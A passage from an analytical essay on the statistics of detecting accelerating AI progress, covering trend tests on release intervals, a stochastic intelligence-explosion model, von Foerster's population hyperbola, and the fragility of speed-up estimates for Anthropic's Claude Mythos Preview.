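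The tests also make different assumptions about how much intervals vary when there is no trend. The order test works for any continuous distribution. The Laplace test assumes a Poisson process, in which the standard deviation of the intervals equals their mean. Such a process often produces both a 10-month and a 2-month interval in a short record, so a decline from one to the other isn't surprising. The same decline would be much more surprising if leaps normally came at fairly regular intervals.

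Kvaløy and Lindqvist describe a correction to the Laplace test that Lewis and Robinson proposed in 1974. Lewis and Robinson had noticed that the test often found trends where none could exist, because the data had more scatter than a Poisson process allows. The correction divides $W$ by the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. In the example record the coefficient is 3.4/6, or 0.56, so the correction raises the statistic to 1.93 and lowers the probability to 2.7%.

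The 2.7% probability is too low to trust. The scatter among four intervals is usually smaller than the true scatter, which inflates the corrected statistic, and the normal approximation used to calculate the probability is meant for long records. A test that shuffles the order of the four intervals can't give a probability below 4.2%, because the observed order is one of 24 possible orders.

A forecaster can reasonably see a hint of acceleration in the example record if they think leaps are naturally regular, but should see very little if they think leaps come at random. Four intervals are too few to show which assumption is right, just as they were too few to identify the family of curves.

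### Progress that speeds itself up

So far the alternative to a steady rate has been vague. With a specific account of how progress accelerates, we can calculate how many leaps an observer would need in order to detect the acceleration. Li and colleagues did this calculation in October 2026 for an *intelligence explosion*, a loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. They started from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises that paper and describes the result of the loop as years of progress in months or less.

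The working paper takes an equation from the economics of growth:

$$\dot A = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $\dot A$ is the speed at which it improves, and $E$ is the amount of research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, effort grows in proportion to software quality. Replacing $E$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

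$$\dot A = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.39 and each doubling takes $2^{-0.39}$, or about 76%, as long as the one before. Even infinitely many such doublings take a finite total time, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which Chan and colleagues interpret as the point where the model breaks down.

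Li and colleagues replaced this smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability by $1+h$, so $h$ is 0.01 for a gain of 1% and 1 for a doubling. The wait for the next improvement is exponentially distributed, with a rate proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$. After $n$ improvements, the rate is

$$q_n = q_0\,(1+h)^{\varepsilon n}$$

where $q_0$ is the starting rate. If each improvement is a doubling, the rate rises by 31% every time. With very small improvements, the random model behaves almost exactly like the smooth equation. Randomness changes when the explosion happens but not whether it does, which depends only on whether $\varepsilon$ is positive.

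### How many improvements it takes to notice

Li and colleagues then considered an idealized observer who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate. She also knows that the rate either stays constant or rises by a stated percentage after each improvement. After a fixed number of waits, she must decide which is true, and she wants at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

The next table gives their results. They set the initial growth rate to the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months, whatever the size of the improvements, so at first 1% improvements arrive about 15 times a month and tenfold jumps about once every 15 months.

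| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to see them (months) | Average time then left (months) | 90% range for the end date (months from the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

When improvements are larger, an observer needs fewer of them to recognise the explosion, because each one changes the rate more. But waiting for them takes up more of the available time. With 1% improvements, the observer can recognise the explosion with 60% of the expected time left. With doublings, less than a tenth is left, and with tenfold jumps, about eight days remain on average.

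The number of observations needed rises more slowly than the acceleration per improvement shrinks, because evidence accumulates as the cube of the number of intervals. Let $\ell$ be the rise in the logarithm of the rate after each improvement. By the $k$-th wait after the first, the two hypotheses differ by $k\ell$ in the logarithm of the rate. The evidence from one wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so the later waits count for much more than the early ones. Adding the squares gives

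$$\frac{\ell^2}{2}\left(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (n-1)^2\right) \approx \frac{\ell^2 n^3}{6}$$

Twice as many intervals therefore provide about eight times as much evidence. The number of intervals needed is proportional to $\ell^{-2/3}$, and for a 5% error rate it is about $3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$ when $\ell$ is small. This formula gives 129 for 1% improvements, which is almost exactly right, and 7.6 for doublings, which is somewhat too low.

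The cube makes it hard to detect shortening intervals in a short record. If leaps are doublings, the same calculation shows that the best possible test on four intervals is wrong about 32% of the time, even when the observer knows the starting rate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If leaps are tenfold jumps, the error with four intervals falls to 6.4%, so a short record can be informative when the acceleration is extreme.

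In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the starting rate and has to estimate it from the same intervals. This makes a fast start hard to distinguish from a slow start followed by acceleration, and leaves only about a quarter of the evidence. Because evidence grows as the cube of the number of improvements, making up the loss takes about 1.59 times as many improvements (the cube root of four). Li and colleagues have conjectured this figure but not proved it. It would raise the requirement for doublings from nine to about 14, by which time only about 2% of the expected time would remain.

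They also give a formula for comparing the two hypotheses when the starting rate is unknown, using only the relative lengths of the intervals. In the example record, those lengths are about 1.6 times as probable if the rate rises by 31% after each leap as if it stays constant. Even the best-fitting increase, about two-thirds per leap, makes them less than 1.8 times as probable. A forecaster who had considered acceleration and a constant rate equally likely should now give acceleration a probability of at most 64%.

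No fixed number of intervals is enough to test for acceleration unless the forecaster specifies how large an acceleration she wants to detect. A rate that rises by a millionth of a percent after each leap produces almost the same records as a constant rate, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss the acceleration about 95% of the time. The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing the smallest acceleration that would matter to her and testing for that.

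These error rates also apply only if the observer tests once, but real forecasters tend to look again after every leap. Suppose someone applies the order test at the 5% level after the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh intervals, and announces a speed-up the first time the result is significant. If there is no trend, the chance of a false announcement is 9.5%. Li and colleagues leave open both the problem of repeated testing and the case in which acceleration begins partway through the record.

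### The end date in the model

The last column of the results table shows how much the end date varies when every parameter is known. With 1% improvements, the many small random waits nearly average out, and the 90% range is less than three months wide. With doublings, the range runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months, and with tenfold jumps, from 6.9 to 57 months. Chan and colleagues added up nine doubling times to get about 17 months, which is the average time for nine doublings in the random model.

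However long we watch the process, the remaining time stays equally uncertain relative to the current average wait. Each improvement shortens all later waits by the same factor, so the future always looks like a scaled copy of the original process. For doublings, the 90% range for the time left is 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average wait, or 2.1 to 7.1 months when that wait is one month.

Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place and should have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Work has to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model begins later than that, at 4.5 months, when there is already a 14% chance that less than 12 months remain.

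Uncertainty about the exponent $\varepsilon$ has a stranger effect. In the smooth version of the model, the time to the end is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate. If $\varepsilon$ could be any small positive number, $T^*$ could be enormously long. Values of $\varepsilon$ near zero may be unlikely, but the waits that they imply grow so fast that the average over all positive values is infinite. The explosion is still certain to come eventually if $\varepsilon$ is positive.

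Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution based on a published 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. It gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1, the condition for an explosion. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. A forecaster who isn't sure of the exponent should quote a median and a range, because the mean date does not exist.

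Intervals can also shrink forever without leading to any end date. Intervals of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 months, where the $n$-th is 10 divided by $n$, approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He concludes that infinite growth by a finite date requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero.

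Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay. If every improvement needs a fixed time, however short, before it helps with research, there is no date at which capability in their model becomes infinite. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still faster than exponential growth.

Li and colleagues warn that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. The size of an improvement is a free parameter that nobody has measured, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. It also assumes an observer who sees each useful idea as soon as it arrives, while real observers see model releases and papers, which are harder to count. For example, a day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error.

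The detection results are more useful than the dates because the number of improvements needed for detection does not depend on the 4.5-month calibration. Real forecasters know less than the imaginary observer, so they will usually need more intervals than she does.

### The population singularity of 2026

People have fitted accelerating curves with finite end dates before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

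$$N = \frac{K}{(t^*-t)^{k}}$$

where $N$ is the population and $t^*$ is the date on which it becomes infinite. The best value of $k$ was 0.99, so the curve was almost exactly a hyperbola. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, and the doubling times shrink by half at every step. The end date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and they announced it as Friday, 13 November 2026.

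The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve fit well, typically missing the population estimates by only about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the method improved as the date came closer. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and someone in 1960 to within about ten.

The day has now passed without incident. For the middle of 2023, the formula gives about 54 billion people, but the actual figure was about 8.1 billion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) found that population followed a hyperbola fairly closely between 1700 and 2000, with an end date of 2030. Growth then fell behind the curve, and Yakovenko now expects the population to peak around 2030. That peak is also an extrapolation, so it deserves some of the same caution.

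The published error of 5.5 years accounted for scatter around the curve, but not for the possibility that people would start having fewer children. Yakovenko also found that the process had changed once before. His fit to the data before 1700 gives an end date of 3130, and he attributes the faster growth after 1700 to industrialisation and fossil fuels. That change, which no earlier data could have revealed, moved the end date by 1,100 years.

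Von Foerster and colleagues predicted what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They had far more data than anyone has on AI leaps, and population is much easier to define than an AI leap.

### Pedersen's hyperbolas

In his deliberately absurd forecast, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas and accepted an end date only if the fit was best at some finite date and got worse for both earlier and later ones. This check is sensible because a hyperbola whose end date is far in the future is almost straight over the period of the data. If the series is really straight, the fit keeps improving as the end date moves later, and the search will return the latest date the analyst allowed.

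The intervals between major AI releases, the test scores and the price of running models all failed this check, so the date depended only on the count of papers about "emergent" behaviour. Without that series, the date moved to the edge of the search range. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

Pedersen concludes from the straight lines that machines are improving at a constant rate. This does not follow for the release intervals, because he inverted them so that shorter ones scored higher, and a rising straight line on that scale means that releases are coming faster. The check shows only that the data contain no sign of a finite end date.

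Passing the check isn't strong evidence either. The number of leaps so far in the example record passes it easily. The best-fitting hyperbola has an end date of about month 40 and accounts for 99% of the variation. If the forecaster lowers the leap threshold from eight points to five, the same invented system still passes and the curve still accounts for 99% of the variation, but the end date moves to about month 100.

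## Why a speed-up factor is fragile

In the example record, leaps came about 2.4 times as fast after month 17 as before it. This speed-up factor is the ratio of two uncertain averages, so it is less certain than either of them.

### The range for a ratio of two means

Suppose the intervals are exponentially distributed, with rate $\lambda_1$ in the earlier period and $\lambda_2$ in the recent one. The true speed-up factor is $\varphi = \lambda_2/\lambda_1$. The forecaster sees $n_1$ earlier intervals with mean $m_1$ and $n_2$ recent intervals with mean $m_2$, so the observed factor is $r = m_1/m_2$.

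In each period, $2\lambda nm$ again has a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and dividing it by those degrees of freedom leaves $\lambda m$. The ratio of two independent variables of this kind has a known distribution, called the F distribution:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 m_1}{\lambda_2 m_2} = \frac{r}{\varphi} \sim F_{2n_1,\,2n_2}$$

With two intervals in each period, there are four degrees of freedom on each side, and the middle 95% of the F distribution lies between 0.104 and 9.60. The observed factor is 17/7, or 2.43, so

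$$\frac{2.43}{9.60} < \varphi < \frac{2.43}{0.104}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0.25 < \varphi < 23$$

The record is compatible with leaps coming 23 times as often as before, or a quarter as often.

A forecaster might instead compare the latest interval with the average of all the earlier ones. The first three intervals average 7.3 months and the last is 2 months, so the speed-up factor is 3.7. This factor is larger, but one recent interval is weaker evidence than two, and the 95% range is 0.09 to 27.

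A steady process often produces factors this large. If the rate never changed, the three leaps between the first and the last would fall at random times within the 24 months. Each would have an 11/12 chance of falling before the final two months. The last interval would be two months or shorter if at least one of the three fell in those final two months, and the chance of that is $1-(11/12)^3$, or 23%.

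More data narrow the range slowly. When both periods contain the same number of intervals, dividing the observed factor by the number in the right-hand column below gives the lower limit, and multiplying by it gives the upper limit.

| Intervals in each period | Divide and multiply by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 2.0 |

A forecaster who sees the rate double needs about 17 intervals in each period, or 34 in all, before the uncertainty range rules out an unchanged rate.

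The ranges would be narrower if leaps tended to come at regular intervals. The gamma curve fitted to the example record has a $k$ of 3.4, which probably exaggerates the regularity. Even if that value is right, the range for the factor of 2.4 shrinks to about 0.8 to 7.4, which still includes 1, meaning no speed-up.

### Short recent intervals

The speed-up factor is the mean of the earlier intervals divided by the most recent one, so when the recent interval is short, a small change in it has a large effect on the factor. Suppose the fourth leap had come one month earlier, in month 21. The earlier mean would fall from 7.3 months to 7, the last interval would grow from 2 months to 3, and the factor would drop from 3.7 to 2.3. If the leap had instead come in month 23, one month later than it did, the last interval would be a single month and the factor would be 7.7.

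Real dates are often uncertain by more than a month. For example, OpenAI demonstrated o3 about four months before releasing it. Averaging over more intervals helps, because the factor of 2.4 stays the same wherever the fourth leap falls between months 17 and 24. But the factor still depends on the date of the third leap, which separates the two periods. Moving that leap one month earlier or later changes the factor to 2.0 or 3.0, respectively.

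Short intervals also pull the average factor upwards. With two intervals in each period and no change in the rate, the observed factor is equally likely to be above or below 1, but its average is 2. This is because a very short recent period can make the factor enormous, while a slowdown can only push it towards zero. If the recent period has only one interval, the average is infinite.

### The choice of breakpoint

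The example record has three possible breakpoints, one at each leap between the first and the last.

| Breakpoint | Mean interval before (months) | Mean interval after (months) | Speed-up factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.30 to 84 |
| Month 17 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.25 to 23 |
| Month 22 | 7.3 | 2 | 3.7 | 0.09 to 27 |

All three factors correctly describe the same five dates. A forecaster who calculates all three and reports the largest is more likely to be misled than one who chose the breakpoint in advance. If the rate is constant, the factor at the last breakpoint has a 23% chance of being at least 3.7, while the largest of the three has a 31% chance.

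A good reason for choosing a breakpoint comes from outside the list of dates. If the developer in the example record had opened a large data centre in month 17, a forecaster could fairly compare the rates before and after it opened. The range would be just as wide, but nobody could suspect the forecaster of searching for the most striking split.

### The counting rule

Lowering the threshold for a leap from eight points to five gives the example record six intervals instead of four: 6, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2 months. The first three average 4.7 months and the last three 3.3, so the speed-up factor falls from 2.4 to 1.4. If the forecaster keeps the breakpoint at month 17 instead of splitting the intervals into equal halves, the factor is only 1.2, because both extra leaps came before month 17.

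The ECI record is similarly sensitive. Counting each release that raised it by at least two points gives four intervals averaging 3.6 months, followed by three averaging 1.7, so leaps seem to have become twice as frequent. With the same breakpoint, raising the threshold to 2.1 points merges two of the recent intervals and cuts the factor to 1.4. Even at the two-point threshold, the 95% range for the factor of 2 runs from about 0.4 to 9.5.

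### Splitting the record after a surprise

People often calculate a speed-up factor because the latest leap came surprisingly soon. They then put the breakpoint just before that leap, so the short interval that prompted the calculation also determines its result.

We can calculate how misleading this is. Suppose leaps come at a constant rate, and a forecaster compares the last interval with the mean of the first three only when the last is the shortest of the four. That happens in a quarter of all records. Within that quarter, the chance that the factor exceeds $r$ is

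$$1-\left(1+\frac{4}{3(r-1)}\right)^{-3}$$

The median factor is 6.1, and 70% of the factors are at least 3.7. A forecaster who works in this way would usually get a larger factor from a steady process than the example record's 3.7.

Waiting for another leap solves part of the problem. The forecaster can fix the breakpoint at, say, month 24 and use only later intervals to judge whether the faster rate has continued. This excludes the interval that first suggested a speed-up.

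### A forecast of GPT-5 for 2028

Changes in interval length can also suggest a slowdown. In early 2025, a forum commenter listed the release dates of OpenAI's first four GPT models. The intervals were 248, 469 and 1,020 days, each about twice as long as the one before. From this pattern, the commenter calculated that GPT-5 "ought to come around September 20, 2028". Exactly doubling the last interval would give a date in mid-October that year.

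GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, more than three years before that date. The interval after GPT-4 was 877 days, shorter than the one before it.

The pattern was based on two ratios, 1.9 and 2.2, which share the middle interval. Each ratio compares just one interval with another, so its 95% range runs from 1/39 of the observed value to 39 times it. For the ratio of 2.2, the range is 0.06 to 85. The next ratio was 0.86, well inside that range.

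The commenter was arguing that a long gap after GPT-4 did not yet show a slowdown relative to the earlier pattern, not predicting a wait until 2028, and noted in the same sentence that Altman had just promised GPT-5 within months. The commenter also thought o1 was already a worthy successor to GPT-4, and counting o1-preview would have ended the interval after 548 days. Another participant pointed out that investment had grown so much that the older waits might not be comparable. Altman's promise, the choice of which models to count, and the growth in investment were all more useful here than the ratio of past intervals.

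### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced a speed-up factor based on capability scores instead of intervals. This *slope ratio* compares how fast the scores rose before and after a breakpoint.

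Anthropic first built its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Anthropic kept only the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and dropped any model that did not set a new company record. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

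Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three preceding record-setting models as the breakpoint and found ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios, in index points a year.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio | Models after the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
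| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview |

Moving the breakpoint to Opus 4.6 barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Mythos Preview is then the only later model. A line can always pass exactly through one new point, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the slope's error. The ratio of 4.28 fits the whole jump into the shortest possible time, while the ratio of 1.86 spreads the same jump over about four and a half months.

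Although Anthropic acknowledged that the trend line used few models, it argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out. This is a reasonable argument that Mythos Preview beat the old trend, but one model isn't enough to establish the slope of a new trend.

Anthropic also checked whether it would have seen a break at each earlier release by refitting the index at each release date with only the data available then. This is the right check for a forecaster who splits a record because of its latest jump, but Anthropic did not report the results.

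### Why the slope is hard to reproduce

The later slope of 67.4 points a year does not match a simple reading of Anthropic's graph. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. A rise of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, or about three times the earlier slope. A slope of 67.4 points a year would have produced a rise of 11.3 points. The post mentions the mismatch and suggests that its reading of the graph may be wrong.

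An error of three points in that reading would be enough, and so would a different date for Mythos Preview. If the eight points took 43 days, the rate would be 67.4 points a year and the model would date from about 20 March. That is between 24 February, when Anthropic first gave its own staff an early version, and the public announcement.

The fitting method could also matter, because if Anthropic joined its two lines at the breakpoint, the later line would start from the earlier trend line, not from Opus 4.6's actual score. But figures Anthropic published with its next model imply that Mythos Preview was about 8 points above the trend line on the day Opus 4.6 was released, so this doesn't close the gap. The text of the system card doesn't give the scores or dates behind the slope, so a misread score and a different date both remain possible explanations.

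The discrepancy affects how people describe the jump. At the earlier slope, a rise of 8 points would take about six months, but multiplying two months by 4.28 gives 8.6 months, the source of the blog post's title.

Measurement error in the scores is larger still. Anthropic described the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. We can roughly estimate their effect by borrowing the range for a later model, Mythos 5.1, which runs from 3.8 points below its estimated score to 7.0 points above. If Mythos Preview's score was equally uncertain, the 8-point rise could have been about 4 to 15 points. The slope ratio would then lie between 1.6 and 5.7, before allowing for error in Opus 4.6's score.

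Anthropic's error bars may also be too narrow. To produce them, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap heavily, so they differ less than fresh sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average of many benchmarks, sampling 80% without repeats gives a range only half as wide as the usual 95% confidence interval. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its ranges probably also tend to be too narrow. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

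### Opus 4.7 and the earlier trend

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. In the new model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above the line, while Opus 4.7 lay only 1.0 point above it, within the error bars of the old trend.

Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the method excludes models that don't set records. To see the effect of this rule, we can hold the earlier line fixed and place the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. The later slope is then 3.6 times the earlier one using only Mythos Preview, 1.4 times using only Opus 4.7, and 2.3 times using the best-fitting line for both.

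There is a good argument for ignoring Opus 4.7, because the method measures the best that Anthropic could do, and a smaller, cheaper model does not make the best one less capable. But ignoring models that don't set a record means that a jump can raise the ratio immediately, and the ratio then falls only if a later record is small or slow to arrive.

Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview only seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, when much of the work on Opus 4.7 must already have been finished.

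### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Other measures showed a much smaller jump. The May 2026 blog post *How good is Mythos?* estimated how many months ahead of various trends the model was.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, compared with Anthropic's earlier models | 5 to 7 | not given |
| Public ECI, estimated from published scores | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with a better coding test and some added benchmarks | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
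| AECI score converted to the public ECI scale | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Several hacking tests combined | 0.75 | 90th percentile: 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | 3 | not given |
| SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test | 10 | not given |

The ten-month figure shows how one bad benchmark can distort an estimate. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved for almost a year. OpenAI then found that at least 16.4% of the problems were defective, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. Mythos Preview nevertheless scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the defective problems. *How good is Mythos?* argues that memorised solutions probably explain part of the result, although Anthropic's analysis concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the gains.

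The choice of comparison group explains part of the gap between the AECI and the public index. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, which had fallen behind the best models from other companies. When a developer catches up with its rivals, its own record jumps even if the field's record keeps rising at its usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out at about the same time, matched Mythos Preview on the comparable hacking tests.

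The two indices also use different benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He thinks coding matters more for whether AI can speed up AI research, so he gives more weight to the AECI. He reads the jump on that index as six months of progress in two months.

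Todd was also told that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, which would make all of Anthropic's scores too high. Such a mistake could exaggerate Mythos Preview's position on the public scale, but it would not affect the slope ratio, which doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Some of these estimates are less independent than they look, because converting an AECI score to the public scale still relies on Anthropic's internal measurements, as a commenter on Todd's article pointed out. The estimates based on published benchmark scores are better evidence. They also suggest a modest lead, but their ranges include both no lead and a lead of four months.

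The speed-up factor also depends on how the model is dated. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by general availability but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement, since the public could not use it. Todd notes that if general release had followed a month later, the jump would have been six months of progress in three months instead of two. With the eyeballed rise of 8 points, the extra month would cut the slope ratio from about 3 to about 2.

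### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic wrote that the rise in slope did not reveal its cause, and that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models". It had set its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI at the equivalent of two years of progress in one, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not met it despite the slope ratios.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers responsible for the identifiable gains, who attributed them to human work. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic kept the details secret, though it gave some external reviewers more information. Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work. This second argument doesn't depend on secret evidence and applies to any capability trend.

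Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two. Research also needs computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* contrasts this with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The disagreement is over how much computing power limits research, and capability scores from so few models cannot settle it.

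Todd favoured two simpler explanations, a fluke and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. A developer can bring future progress forward by training a much larger model, but can't keep increasing the size that quickly.

### A step or a steeper slope

A single large training run might lift capability once and leave the later rate of progress unchanged. The slope ratio would still rise at first. Let $b$ be the old slope, $J$ the size of the lift and $\Delta$ the time since the breakpoint. A line drawn from the old trend at the breakpoint to the latest record has a slope of $b + J/\Delta$, so the slope ratio is

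$$1 + \frac{J}{b\,\Delta}$$

With the later figures for Mythos Preview, $J$ is 5.8 points and $b$ is 13.6 points a year, so the ratio is 3.6 after two months. If later records stay 5.8 points above the old trend, the ratio falls to 1.9 after six months and 1.4 after a year, even though the actual rate of progress never changes. If the model had arrived one month after the breakpoint instead of two, the ratio would have started at 6.1.

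As later models are added, a ratio that keeps falling towards 1 therefore suggests a single step, while one that settles above 1 suggests that progress has become faster. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic favoured the single step. Recent models were all above the old trend by similar margins, and Anthropic took this to mean that the jump had raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up progress. It reported no new slope ratio in the text.

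The AECI scores behind that conclusion were 159.5 for Mythos 5, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 162.0 for Mythos 5.1, each with a 95% range 9 to 11 points wide. Measurements this imprecise could fit an unchanged slope or a moderately steeper one. Anthropic also warned that its internal signs of acceleration lag behind events, so it would have struggled to detect a very recent change.

By November, the single step no longer seemed to fully explain the rise, because METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of AECI scores with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. A forecaster who allows for a step will therefore report a smaller acceleration than one who attributes the whole rise to a change in slope.

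The disagreement continued after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that month. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited METR's estimate in objecting to the company's decision that the new model still did not meet its threshold for automated research.

Newer scores do not resolve the question by themselves. In December, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) quoted an AECI of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. This is more than 17 points above the score Anthropic had published for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models, and warns that scores from different editions do not match exactly. A forecaster should therefore calculate a slope from scores in a single edition.

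Even with consistent scores, the forecaster has to decide whose record to split. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in late 2026, looks at each developer's best ECI score over time. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have been a delayed version of OpenAI's. As nostalgebraist points out, this does not mean that the whole field now moves four times as fast.

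## What the full series of model scores adds

A list of leaps leaves out most of the record, including the size of each gain, any progress between leaps, and the error in the scores. A forecaster who keeps every score can fit a trend to capability itself.

Suppose each leap in the example record after the first added exactly eight points. Adding back the two six-point rises that the forecaster initially ignored gives seven scores.

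| Month | 0 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained since month 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

A straight line through these scores rises by 22 points a year. The standard error of its slope is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $t_i$ are the dates, $\bar t$ is their average and $s$ is the typical distance of a score from the line, here about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 18 to 26 points a year, so the upper limit is 1.4 times the lower one. For the mean interval, calculated from four intervals, it was eight times. The speed-up also looks smaller. With the breakpoint at month 17, the later line is 1.3 times as steep as the earlier one, whereas counting leaps gave a factor of 2.4.

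However, the formula assumes that the scores deviate from the trend line independently, for example through measurement error. If capability rises only in jumps at random times, an early jump lifts every later score, so the deviations are not independent. The record then provides only six jumps from which to estimate the pace. Even if all the jumps were the same size, the range would be about 8 to 43 points a year. Real model series probably fall between these two cases, so ranges from ordinary trend lines tend to be too narrow.

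### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI used full series of scores to test whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | A constant pace |
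| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A constant pace in each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a trend with one breakpoint | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | A rising pace, with the sharpness set by $p$ |
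| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite capability at a finite date |

For the time horizon, even the single line means exponential growth, because Epoch AI had already taken logarithms.

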